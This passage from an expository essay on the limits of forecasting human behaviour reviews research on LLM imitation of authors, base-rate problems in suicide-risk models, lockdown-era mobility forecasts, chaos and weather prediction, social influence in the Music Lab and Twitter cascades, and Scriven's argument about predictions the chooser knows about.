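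The imitations also shared little wording with the originals, although the models had a summary of the content. The imitations scored 0.23 to 0.26 on a measure of how many words two texts share in the same order, where 1 means identical.

*PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found that language-model imitations of 50 bloggers were less like their targets than other bloggers' writing was. On a similarity scale from a model trained to recognise authors, two sets of posts by the same blogger scored 0.756 on average, and posts by two different bloggers scored 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508 against their targets, and text written with no information about the blogger scored 0.484. The instructions had some effect, because imitations of the same blogger resembled each other more than imitations of different bloggers did. But the model's own style showed much more strongly than the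 differences between bloggers. The main test used a single model with 32 billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

A high similarity score can also come from copying. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus, imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro seemed by far the best, but it had copied 690 to 743 sentences word for word from the samples it was given. The reviewers had repeated only 58 sentences between two sets of their own reviews. Telling the model not to copy made little difference.

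Five of the six models imitated a reviewer more closely when that person's own reviews were similar to one another. This agrees with the findings on movement and shopping, where people with repetitive habits are the easiest to predict. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference.

A model imitates an author's style much better after training on the author's complete works than when given a few samples. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by GPT-4o and by graduate students from leading American writing programmes. When the model had only instructions and sample excerpts, readers with the same kind of training as the students strongly preferred the students' imitations. The researchers then trained a separate version of the model on the works of each of 30 living authors. After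 that, these readers judged the model's passage closer to the author's style about 74% of the time, and general readers did so about 80% of the time.

A model can therefore learn style well enough to beat skilled human imitators, at least in passages of up to 450 words. But even these passages overlapped only slightly with the authors' own text, scoring between 0.16 and 0.23 on the same 0-to-1 measure.

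The one situation in which a model can give an author's actual next sentence, and the thousand after it, is when it has memorized the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes a model that reproduced the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, with most differences in formatting and in British or American wording. This is leakage, because the model had seen the book in training.

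The imitation tests with bloggers and novelists measure even less forecasting than they appear to. Wang, Sawant, Chakrabarty and their colleagues all told the model what the passage was about so that they could study style separately. That is sensible for their purpose, but it means the instructions already included the open-ended part of the choice, which is what to write about and what happens next. A forecast of a novelist's next chapter would have to work without that information.

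## Rare and unprecedented events

Collecting records on more people helps predict rare events but does little for unprecedented ones, though people often explain both kinds of failure by saying the event was too unusual to foresee. Death by suicide within a year is rare, but health records contain many thousands of past cases for a model to learn from, whereas nobody's phone records contained a precedent for the lockdowns of spring 2020.

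### Why most warnings of rare events are wrong

Suppose an outcome will happen to 1 person in 1,000, and a model has a *sensitivity* (also called recall) of 80%, meaning it flags 80 of every 100 people who will have the outcome. Its *specificity* is 90%, meaning it doesn't flag 90 of every 100 people who won't.

Among 100,000 people, 100 will have the outcome, and the model flags 80 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 99,900, which is 9,990 people. So only 80 of its 10,070 flags are right, or 0.8%. In general, the share of flags that are right (the precision) is

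(sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

Even with a sensitivity of 100%, the share of correct flags would rise only to 1.0%, because nearly all the flags come from the much larger group who will be fine. For half the flags to be correct, the model could wrongly flag only 80 of the 99,900 people in that group, the same number it correctly flags now. That requires a specificity of 99.92%, or 125 times fewer false alarms.

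| Base rate | Flags that are right (sensitivity 80%, specificity 90%) | Specificity needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 91.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.5% | 99.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 99.92% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 99.992% |

Medical researchers often summarise a model by its *likelihood ratio*, which is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Here it is 0.8/0.1, or 8, so the model is eight times as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who won't. A flag multiplies a person's odds of the outcome by 8. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it turns odds of 1 to 999 into 8 to 999, a probability still below 1%.

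### Too few cases to learn from

Rarity also makes it harder to build a good model. At the same base rate, the records of 100,000 patients contain only 100 cases. In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models and found a median of 137 people with the outcome and a median of 150 quantities that a model might have to estimate. They applied a standard of at least ten cases per quantity. By that standard and a similar one for tests on new patients, 77% of the samples were too small.

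For 41 of the models, researchers tried to make up for the shortage of rare cases, for example by giving the model extra copies of them or leaving out most of the other cases. The copies contain no new information about who is at risk, but they make the outcome look common. If half the people in the training data have the outcome, the model can give an 89% chance to someone whose real chance is 0.8%. Researchers can correct the probabilities afterwards, but they did so for only one of the 41 models.

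A test can mislead in the same way if researchers use equal numbers of cases and non-cases. The example model would then be right about 89% of the people it flagged. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists a study of 600 children in emergency departments, nearly half of whom had harmed themselves, in which 90% of flags were right. In another study it lists, of 170,238 hospital patients, about 0.1% harmed themselves and only 1.6% of flags were right, even though the model had a higher likelihood ratio (13.7 against 10.4).

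### The evidence on suicide

Suicide is the best-studied rare outcome of this kind. About 800,000 people die by suicide worldwide each year, but Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) note in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that the risk in most populations is below 1%.

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over that time. But few of the studies had looked at several risk factors together, so the researchers recommended using machine learning to combine the factors.

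Models that combine many factors predict suicide better, but most of their flags are still wrong. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 64 models covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most had good overall classification scores, yet in most of them no more than 1% of the people flagged went on to die by suicide.

Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models, most of them published since 2020. In studies that followed groups of patients over time, the models flagged 45% of the people who later died by suicide and about 5% of everyone else. Their likelihood ratio was about 10, no better than that of older risk questionnaires. Such a model would be correct for about 0.1% of the people it flagged in the general population, and about 17% of those it flagged among people leaving hospital after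 treatment for self-harm. The estimates are uncertain, because the reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion, calling blanket criticism of these models "not evidence-based". They looked mainly at how well the models rank people, using the *C index*, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who will have the outcome than to a random person who won't. Random guessing would score 0.5. The median in tests on new groups of patients was 0.81, about as good as for models of heart disease. Five of the 167 models also gave roughly accurate probabilities on new patients, although some of those predicting death put the risk two to four times too high for the patients they ranked highest.

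The two reviews agree more than their conclusions suggest. The C index compares a person who will have the outcome with one who won't, so the base rate doesn't affect it. In *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* (Wen, Luo and Wang, 2026), one group of models scored 0.83 on a similar measure for self-injury, which is common among adolescents. Those models rank people about as well as the suicide models do, but they should be right about far more of the people they flag because self-injury is more common than suicide.

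More complex models have done little better. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared simple and elaborate models for predicting suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health clinic. An attempt followed 11.1% of the visits ranked in the top 1% for risk by the best combination of models, compared with 10.4% of those ranked in the top 1% by the original simple model.

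*Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a transformer, the same type of model as life2vec. The 5% of patients it ranked at highest risk included 41% of those who died by suicide within a week of leaving hospital and 45% of those who did so within 180 days. But only 0.19% of the flagged patients died by suicide within the week, compared with 1.6% within 180 days. A shorter time horizon usually makes forecasting easier, but it also makes a rare event rarer. As a result, nearly all warnings about the next few days, which doctors may need most, will be false.

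### Ranking people by risk

A model that can't tell which individuals will die by suicide may still identify a small group in which many of the suicides will occur. Kessler, Warner and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Suicides After Psychiatric Hospitalization in US Army Soldiers*, studied 53,769 hospital stays by soldiers with a psychiatric diagnosis, 68 of which were followed by suicide within a year. Their model used administrative data, including soldiers' medical histories and army careers. The 5% of stays it ranked as highest risk were followed by 36 of the 68 suicides (53%).

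Suicide followed 1.3% of the stays the model flagged, about 21 times the rate for the rest. The model was still wrong about nearly 99% of the flagged stays, but as with advertising clicks, its ranking is very informative.

The 53% is probably a little too high, because the researchers narrowed 421 variables to the 131 related to suicide in the same records, then chose among 20 versions of the model partly by this score. With only 68 deaths, chance alone could also move it by about 12 percentage points either way.

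In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) find the results of a 1983 study of suicide prediction "eerily familiar". The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny had classed 803 of 4,800 men admitted to a veterans' hospital as high-risk. Over five years, 30 of those 803 men died by suicide, as did 37 of the others. About 96% of the high-risk group did not die by suicide, and more than half the suicides occurred outside it.

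The later model looks much better at ranking risk, though. Pokorny's high-risk group was 17% of the patients and had 45% of the deaths, while the soldiers' high-risk group was 5% of the stays and had 53% of the deaths. The share of correct flags fell from 3.7% to 1.3% because the base rate was about eleven times lower. That was partly because Pokorny followed his patients for five years, while the soldiers were followed for one. The populations also differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that precision alone is a poor measure of progress on rare events.

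### When a risk score justifies acting

Whether such a ranking is useful depends on how people use it. Suppose follow-up calls would prevent one in ten of the soldiers' deaths.

| Group | Hospital stays | Deaths prevented | Stays covered per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% by risk | 2,689 | 3.6 | about 750 |
| Everyone else | 51,080 | 3.2 | about 16,000 |

If the calls cost $20 per patient, preventing a death costs about $15,000 in the top group and $320,000 in the rest. Many health services would pay either amount, so they should call everyone and don't need the score. Nielssen and colleagues make this argument about any effective and harmless measure, because even patients with low scores are at much higher risk than the general public.

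If the programme costs $2,000 per patient, the figures become $1.5 million and $32 million. A service might pay the first but not the second, in which case the ranking matters. So the case for using a score is strongest for measures that do no harm but cost too much to give to everyone.

Predicting suicide risk can be useful even if very few of the patients flagged would die by suicide. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* cites an economic study of American primary care, which estimated that safety planning and phone calls are worth their cost if at least 0.07% of flagged patients would die by suicide, and a course of therapy if at least 0.2% would. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, 0.26% of the patients in the top 5% of predicted risk died by suicide within 90 days. That is above both thresholds, but these patients were seeing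 mental health specialists, so the primary care thresholds may not apply exactly.

The calculation is very different when a measure harms people who were wrongly flagged. Suppose hospitals kept everyone in the highest-risk group of soldiers against their will for a year, and this prevented every suicide. About 74 of every 75 stays would have been extended unnecessarily. Nielssen and colleagues conclude that a patient's assessed risk alone is not enough to justify detention. Kessler and colleagues warn that even a milder measure, intensive follow-up, could draw superiors' attention and damage a soldier's career.

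A low score can also do harm if it reassures staff who would otherwise have looked more closely. Spittal and colleagues object that using scores to allocate treatment leaves out most of the people who will die. They want every patient treated for self-harm to get an assessment of their needs, treatment for the risks that can be changed, and aftercare shown to work. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that services with limited resources have to decide who gets the most help, and now do so on clinicians' judgement alone.

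The disagreement is therefore less about accuracy than about whether there is enough good treatment for everyone. Accuracy figures also can't show whether patients do better when their doctors see a score. That would take a trial comparing clinics that use scores with clinics that don't.

### When the past stops being a guide

Lockdowns posed a different problem because models had no earlier cases to train on. In *Mixing Individual and Collective Behaviours to Predict Out-of-Routine Mobility*, Bontorin, Centellegher and colleagues (2024) measured how accurate forecasts of people's movements remained in 2020. They used GPS data from about two million anonymous phone users in New York, Boston and Seattle, and divided each city into rectangles of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres. A forecast counted as correct if the person's next location was among the model's top five predictions.

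One model used only the person's own earlier journeys, and another used everyone's journeys from the same starting point. A third combined the two, giving more weight to everyone's journeys when the person's own journeys from that point had been hard to predict. All three learned from data collected before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March. The table shows their accuracy in the first and fifth months after that date.

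| City | Own journeys | Everyone's journeys | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 48% → 29% | 54% → 52% | 66% → 57% |
| Boston | 49% → 26% | 63% → 62% | 70% → 64% |
| Seattle | 42% → 24% | 58% → 54% | 65% → 58% |

On average, the model that relied on people's own journeys lost 44% of its accuracy between the first month and the fifth, while the crowd model lost about 5%. Lockdown is probably not the only cause, because personal routines drift anyway and accuracy kept falling through the summer as restrictions eased. The study has no ordinary year for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of lockdown from ordinary drift.

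Mises's claim about constants needs this kind of test, and the result is mixed. Individual routines broke down quickly, but the patterns in where people go from a given place mostly held. An event with no precedent in one person's records can still be common in other people's. For example, a man who stops commuting may start walking to the nearest park, a trip thousands of his neighbours have made before.

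Unprecedented events can also make the behavior of large groups harder to predict. Electricity use fell sharply in the spring of 2020, and *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) compared demand forecasts for the period before 21 March with forecasts for the lockdown that followed. The average error rose by more than five percentage points, and for some models it almost tripled. In normal times, a whole region's demand is much easier to forecast than one person's behavior because individual differences average out.

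### Why more of the old data doesn't help

Suppose a woman took the train to work on 95% of weekdays before a lockdown and on 2% after it began. With 20 days of pre-lockdown records, a model will usually estimate her earlier rate to within about 10 percentage points, and with 2,000 days to within about one point. Both estimates describe her old habit, so on the first day of lockdown both are wrong by roughly 93 points.

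More data normally reduces learning error. But after a break, more data from before it only brings the forecast closer to the old average, and the learning error settles at the squared difference between the old and new averages, here (0.95 − 0.02)², or about 0.86. A forecaster with ten years of records from before the break would be just as wrong as one with ten weeks, and would probably be more confident.

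Old records help a little in estimating how likely an unprecedented event is. If an event has not happened in n years, and its chance is the same and independent each year, then any yearly chance up to about 3/n is still reasonably compatible with the record. A century without the event doesn't rule out a yearly chance of 3%. A longer record would lower that limit but still couldn't show what people will do when the event comes.

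New data helps much more, even in small amounts. The electricity researchers improved their forecasts by adjusting the models with a few observations from the lockdown. Adding data on how much people were moving around reduced the errors by 25–40%. Movement data helps because it changes when behaviour changes, whereas the date and the weather, which demand forecasts normally rely on, don't reflect a lockdown.

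The equivalent for the woman would be a few days of data on her new routine, or records from a city that had locked down earlier. On the first morning, a forecaster may have neither, but can still reason from what has changed. If her office is closed, she won't be travelling to it, whatever her past records show.

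## Chaos, chance events and the influence of other people

A forecast can fail because of a large event with obvious effects, such as a lockdown, or because of something too small for anyone to record. People often call the second case chaos, but in mathematics the word has a narrower meaning, and chaos limits forecasts in a specific way.

### What chaos is

A chaotic system follows fixed rules, so the same starting state always leads to the same future, but tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially while the system stays within bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives "multiply by 1.1" as an example of a rule that isn't chaotic, because the numbers keep growing and never return to where they started. Scientists and mathematicians haven't agreed on one definition, but this one is enough for forecasting.

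A chaotic rule can be very simple. One example is to multiply a number between 0 and 1 by 1 minus itself, multiply the result by 4, and repeat both steps with each new answer. The table shows the results for two starting numbers that differ by 0.001.

| Step | Starting from 0.300 | Starting from 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 |
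| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 |

By step 10, you can predict almost nothing about one sequence from the other. The gap between them doubles at each step on average, but in step 3 it shrinks from 0.0044 to 0.0012, so some moments are better than others for making a forecast.

Chaos differs from randomness because starting from exactly 0.300 gives 0.043 at step 10 every time, whereas a die can land differently on every throw. Chaos also differs from complication. A mechanical clock has far more parts than this one-line rule, but a clock that is a minute slow today will still be about a minute slow tomorrow.

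### How far ahead a forecast can reach

While the error in a forecast is small, it grows roughly like this:

error after time t = starting error × e^(λt)

The number λ, called the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the average rate at which small differences grow. A forecaster who can tolerate an error up to some size can solve for the time when the forecast stops being useful:

T = (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / starting error)

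Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day, and the starting error is a thousandth of the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so the horizon T is about 20 days. Instruments ten times more accurate would extend the horizon by only 6.6 days, and instruments a million times more accurate would extend it by about 40 days.

In a chaotic system, even a large improvement in measurement adds only a little to how long predictions stay accurate. By contrast, if a clock loses a little time each day, setting its speed ten times more precisely keeps it within a minute of the right time for ten times as long.

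### The weather

The standard example of chaos is the weather. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that three short equations for the movement of a heated fluid could behave chaotically. The rule that nobody can forecast the weather more than about two weeks ahead comes from a 1966 report, according to Vonich and Hakim (2025) in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, though people often credit it to Lorenz. The figure was extrapolated from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

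Newer estimates are similar. Zhang and Emanuel (2019), in *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?*, found that forecasts outside the tropics are useful for about 10 days, and that starting data ten times more accurate would add up to five more. By the formula, a five-day gain corresponds to errors doubling every day and a half.

The formula may overstate how far ahead we can predict, because Lorenz argued in 1969 that smaller errors grow faster. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days to a forecast, the next adds two and a half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. All possible improvements together would then add less than ten days. Some researchers call this the "real" butterfly effect, and it would put an absolute limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast.

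Machine-learning weather models trained on about 40 years of past weather now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. This was unexpected, because one earlier estimate, cited in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), was that forecasting from past records would take 10^30 years of data. The estimate was for a method that looked for a past day closely matching today, and neural networks don't need a near-match. This is a reason to be cautious about any argument that people will stay unpredictable because nobody could ever collect enough data.

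Vonich and Hakim used one of these models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to see whether forecasts could be useful beyond two weeks. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting state until the model's forecast matched the following 14 days of weather as closely as possible. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. For 61 of the starting times, they matched 32 days instead of 14, and those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

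But the adjustment used the weather that the model was supposed to forecast, and the 27.5 days fall inside the 32 days the researchers had fitted. The version fitted to only 14 days stayed better than an ordinary forecast until about day 30. That is not very surprising, because anyone who has seen the weather up to day 14 can start a new forecast there and expect it to be useful for another ten days or so. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting states to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the gain came from correcting GraphCast's mistakes. Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to find such starting states in time to use them.

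They still think the result suggests that large weather patterns are predictable for a month or more. If small errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, they argue, no starting state should have worked for longer. But GraphCast may be more predictable than the atmosphere. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that, for the one starting date they tested, four newer machine-learning models also reproduce the fast early growth of small errors poorly.

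Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes such as individual storm clouds. A model therefore learns their average effect on the larger weather without the errors they bring. In the version of Pangu-Weather that moves forward an hour at a time instead of a day, small errors grew much faster, more as they do in physics-based models, and forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. Leaving out detail can therefore improve a forecast, and how long a model's runs from slightly different starting conditions stay similar is a poor guide to how long the real system is predictable.

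Chaotic systems still have predictable averages. In the one-line rule above, almost any starting number gives a long-run average of 0.5, and the sequence spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1. Forecasters can't say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next year, but they know how often it rains there in October. Within the horizon, they run a model many times from slightly different starting states, and if 30% of the runs produce rain, they forecast a 30% chance. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the idea that chaotic systems are unpredictable a myth.

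### Are people's choices chaotic?

The best evidence that people's choices might be chaotic comes from a laboratory game. Sterman (1988), in *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System*, had 49 people, including students, economists and several company presidents, manage investment in a simulated economy by deciding how much machinery to order in each of 36 rounds. Early in the game, demand rose once by about a tenth and then stayed constant. Most players ordered far too much, partly because they forgot about machinery that was already on its way, and then cut their orders to nothing when it all arrived. Only four brought the economy back into balance by the end.

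Sterman then fitted a formula to each player's orders, adjusting one number for how strongly the player reacted to a shortage and another for how much the player took earlier orders into account. The formulas explained 85% of the variation in the orders they were fitted to. He simulated each formula for at least 10,000 rounds. Thirty of the 49 settled down, eight repeated in a cycle, and eleven (22%) were chaotic.

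The chaos was in the formulas, not in the players' 36 rounds of play, and it grew slowly. Sterman calculated that someone who could measure the state of a typical chaotic economy to within about 12% could forecast it for about 75 rounds, twice the length of the game. In a forecast of a player's next order, the 15% of variation that the formulas missed would have caused errors immediately, while chaos would have had little effect.

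There were also signs that players learned within a few cycles and moved towards the stable formulas. This is a problem for the idea that people's decisions can be chaotic, because chaos requires fixed rules and learning changes them. As Sterman put it, "Electrons do not learn". In a second game, Mosekilde, Larsen and Sterman had people run a simplified chain of production and distribution, which also led to formulas with complex behaviour. This evidence has the same weakness, because it comes from simulating the formulas.

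The evidence for chaos is even weaker outside the laboratory. *The futility of long-term predictions in bipolar disorder* interprets people's repeated ratings of their own mood as chaotic, and more so in healthy people than in patients. The researchers acknowledge that a single series of ratings may be too little to show how mood works, and the ratings measure mood rather than choices. In *Quantifying Sensitive Dependence of Initial Condition Using Structural Equation Modeling*, Moulder and Boker (2019) warn that the usual methods for estimating Lyapunov exponents are sensitive to noise and give errors on human data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that an exponential curve can be fitted to any growth in uncertainty, so finding one is weak evidence of chaos.

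Nobody seems to have shown that any real person's everyday choices are chaotic in the strict sense. *How Stable, Really?*, a paper on fluctuations in personality and mood, treats this as a question researchers can now investigate with newer methods. Ruling out chaos would also be hard, because telling it from noise takes long, precise records, and records of people are rarely both long and precise.

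### Accidents from outside

A better argument for unpredictability is that people react to chaotic systems, even if they aren't chaotic themselves. For example, a storm that nobody could have forecast a month earlier closes an airport, and a woman who misses her flight never meets the man who would have offered her a job. Other outside events, such as a road accident, may not be chaotic in the strict sense, but a forecaster who has only the woman's records can't foresee them either. The deaths and family crises that disrupted some children's schooling were events of this kind.

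Measuring the starting state of a chaotic system more precisely always extends the forecast a little, but knowing more about a person doesn't help predict accidents, because their cause isn't in the person. Accidents limit a forecast more the further ahead it looks. If someone has a one in a thousand chance each day of an event that changes their life in a lasting way, they have a 97% chance of getting through a month without one, but only an 11% chance of getting through six years.

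Sterman asked whether random shocks might outweigh the effect of chaos in real economies, but left the question open. They probably do in forecasts of a person's life years ahead, because one accident can change a life at once, while a tiny difference in mood would have to grow for a long time to do so, if it grew at all.

Most chance events don't change anything for long, though, because people soon return to their routines. A man whose train is cancelled takes the next one, gets to his desk at 9:20 instead of 9:00, and goes home at the usual time. The effect of the delay shrinks over the day, instead of growing as it would in a chaotic system. A chance event harms a forecast more when it affects a choice that people make once and can't easily undo, such as which university to attend.

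### Fourteen thousand listeners

The influence of other people is another source of disturbance, and it is easier to measure because researchers can run the same situation several times. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in 2006 with Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to songs and download the ones they liked for free. According to *Of Songs and Men*, which analyses the results, the site had 14,341 participants, mostly teenagers, and 48 songs by essentially unknown bands.

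Some visitors saw only the songs, while others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each one. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. They did this twice, once with weaker social influence and once with stronger influence, where the site listed the songs in order of popularity. The separate worlds let the researchers see how the same songs fared when history was rerun, which is impossible with real hits.

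The same song did better in some worlds than in others, so its success did not depend only on how good it was. Social influence made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less popular, and it made the same song's share of downloads differ more between worlds. Both effects were larger when the influence was stronger. Quality still had some effect. *Predictability in an unpredictable artificial cultural market* (2009) concludes that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

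In a simple model, two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor downloads one of them with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. A few early choices, made by chance, change the odds for everyone who comes later. After 1,000 visitors, the first song's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If visitors can't see the counts and each picks at random, the share will almost always be between 45% and 55%.

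Individual deviations average out in a large group only if they are largely independent, as they are in a region's electricity use. When people copy one another, their deviations add up, and the total can be as hard to forecast as a single choice.

### The listener and the song

The Music Lab result shows that nobody could have forecast exactly which songs would win before the site opened, even with perfect knowledge of their quality. It doesn't imply that a single listener becomes harder to predict when she can see what others chose, and in the simple model she becomes easier to predict.

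Suppose a forecaster can see the same download counts as the next visitor. Without social influence, the best guess about which of the two songs she will download is right half the time. With social influence, one song is usually well ahead by the time a late visitor arrives, and guessing that she will download the leading song is right 75% of the time on average. Social influence therefore makes her choice easier to predict, although it makes each song's success harder to predict.

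This depends on the forecaster knowing what is on her screen. If the forecast has to be made before the site opens, nobody knows which song will be ahead, and the guess is again right only half the time. Real visitors have tastes of their own and don't copy others this closely, so the effect would be smaller. But the example suggests why a person's own records may not be enough. The same listener with the same taste might download different songs in different worlds, and nobody could tell from her past which world she was going to be in, though the company that runs the site would know.

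Songs also become easier to forecast as time passes, whereas the weather on a given date becomes easier to forecast only as that date approaches. In the simple model, once 100 visitors have chosen, the first song's final share is usually within about 10 percentage points of its share at that point. *Predictability and Prediction for an Experimental Cultural Market* (2009) presents methods that use the Music Lab data to pick the winners very early in a market's life.

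### Does the result hold up?

Later experiments broadly support the Music Lab but disagree about the cause. In the strong version, the most popular songs were also at the top of the list, where people are more likely to look. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews studies that separated the effect of position from that of social influence. One found that position mattered about twice as much as social influence, and another that ranking did more than social influence to make outcomes unpredictable. A further version, run in a supervised computer lab, found no evidence of social influence.

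The 2021 study was a conceptual replication. Its participants, like those in the Music Lab, were unpaid, recruited online and interested in the subject. The study reports that social influence led to a variety of local trends.

A theoretical paper, *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015), argues that social influence doesn't have to make a market unpredictable. In its model, if the site ranks songs by quality instead of popularity, the same songs always become blockbusters, and social influence helps them succeed. This requires knowing each song's quality in advance, which is usually difficult, but it means that part of the unpredictability comes from the website's design and not from the listeners.

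### Cascades on Twitter

The Music Lab was small and artificial, but Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to forecast success on a real platform with a huge amount of data. A link posted on Twitter and passed on by others forms a *cascade*, whose size is the number of retweets. The researchers used 852 million tweets from February 2015 that linked to 100 popular English-language sites. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last, using only information available before each tweet.

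Models that used only a tweet's content, including how well the same link had done before, had an R² below 0.05. Adding basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, raised this to nearly 0.2. Adding how often the user's earlier tweets had been retweeted raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete data. The user's past retweet counts alone predicted almost as well as all the other information combined. As with height and household income, the best predictor was an earlier measurement of nearly the same thing.

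The remaining error could come from missing information or from chance. To see how much chance alone would cause, Martin and colleagues simulated tweets spreading through a network of 7 million users. Each cascade started from one user and spread at random, with a fixed probability that each person would pass the tweet on. The forecaster knew exactly who had started it and how contagious it was. When all tweets were equally contagious, the best possible R² was 0.93, probably because a cascade's size depended mostly on how many followers the first user had. When contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average, the best possible R² fell to 0.60, although the forecaster still knew each tweet's exact value. This is likely because a few very contagious tweets can become huge, and the size of a huge cascade varies a lot from one run to the next.

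The ceiling dropped further when the forecaster's knowledge was imperfect. In one setting, it fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the error in the forecaster's estimate of contagiousness grew from 20% to 30%. The researchers conclude that the realistic limit is probably close to the 0.48 they achieved.

That may be right, but the simulation can't establish it. Each simulated user decides by a random draw, so the simulation assumes the randomness whose effect it measures. Real followers have reasons for passing something on, and a platform that knew more about those followers might predict some of their decisions. Martin and colleagues say that a more realistic network could give different limits. R² also gives great weight to the few largest cascades, so a model could forecast most tweets well and still score badly.

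None of these scores measures how well anyone can predict what a single follower will do. Suppose a user has 1,000 followers, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of retweeting a given post. The forecast "this follower won't retweet it" is right 99.9% of the time. The total is harder to predict, because there is a 37% chance of no retweets, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. But the forecast for a single follower has no skill, because it is the same for every follower. Predicting which followers will retweet is a rare-event problem, and the outcome depends partly on whether a follower happens to open the app before the post has moved too far down the feed.

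## Predictions the person knows about

A forecast about a person can change what that person does once they hear it, unlike a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather. More data about the person doesn't remove this problem, because the forecast causes the change after the records end.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two everyday examples. A traffic service's prediction that a route will be quiet is *self-defeating* if drivers switch to that route and fill it up. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and shows it prominently, the prediction is *self-fulfilling* because the visitor becomes more likely to watch it.

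A person can react to a forecast without being told it. In Scriven's *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), an insurer refuses to cover a driver because of his record. The driver can infer that the insurer expects him to crash again, so he may drive more carefully and prove the insurer wrong.

Nearly all the studies described so far avoided the problem because the researchers scored their forecasts on choices people had already made or didn't tell people the forecast.

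### Someone who does the opposite

Suppose Nora is choosing between tea and coffee and is determined to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts. If a forecaster tells her she will order tea, she orders coffee, and vice versa. So any prediction he tells her will be wrong, however much he knows about her.

Yet Nora is very easy to predict. If the forecaster writes "coffee", seals it in an envelope and tells her "tea", the sealed forecast will be right. He can know what she will choose, but because she is stubborn, he can't truthfully tell her.

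Scriven, a philosopher, argued that in some cases even the sealed forecast is impossible. He imagined a chooser who works out the forecast for herself:

1. The forecaster has certain information about the chooser. She is rational, and she wants above all to make his forecast false.
2. She knows what information he has, and she has the time and computing power to work out anything that follows from it.
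3. Suppose the information implies that she will order tea. She works this out too and orders coffee, so the forecast is false.
4. So the information implies either a false forecast or none at all.

Sealing the prediction in an envelope doesn't help, because she can work it out without opening the envelope. As Scriven put it, "Secret predictions are still predictions; unmakable ones are not." Collecting more data about her doesn't help either if she has the same data. The forecaster can succeed if she is wrong about what he knows. Scriven thought he should then save this advantage for an occasion when a lot is at stake, since using it may reveal it to her.

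Reversing his prediction doesn't help the forecaster, because the chooser can work out the reversal too. However many times he changes his mind, he has to settle on one forecast, and she will then choose something else.

She can't defeat every forecaster, though. If her only options are tea and coffee and one forecaster predicts each, one of them will be right. Scriven notes that the number of forecasters a chooser can defeat at once is one fewer than the number of options.

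### Who finishes calculating

The philosopher David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven had unknowingly assumed that the forecaster and the chooser can both finish their calculations. If the forecaster can't finish, his failure shows only that he needed a better computer, and if the chooser can't finish, she never learns the forecast and so can't defeat it.

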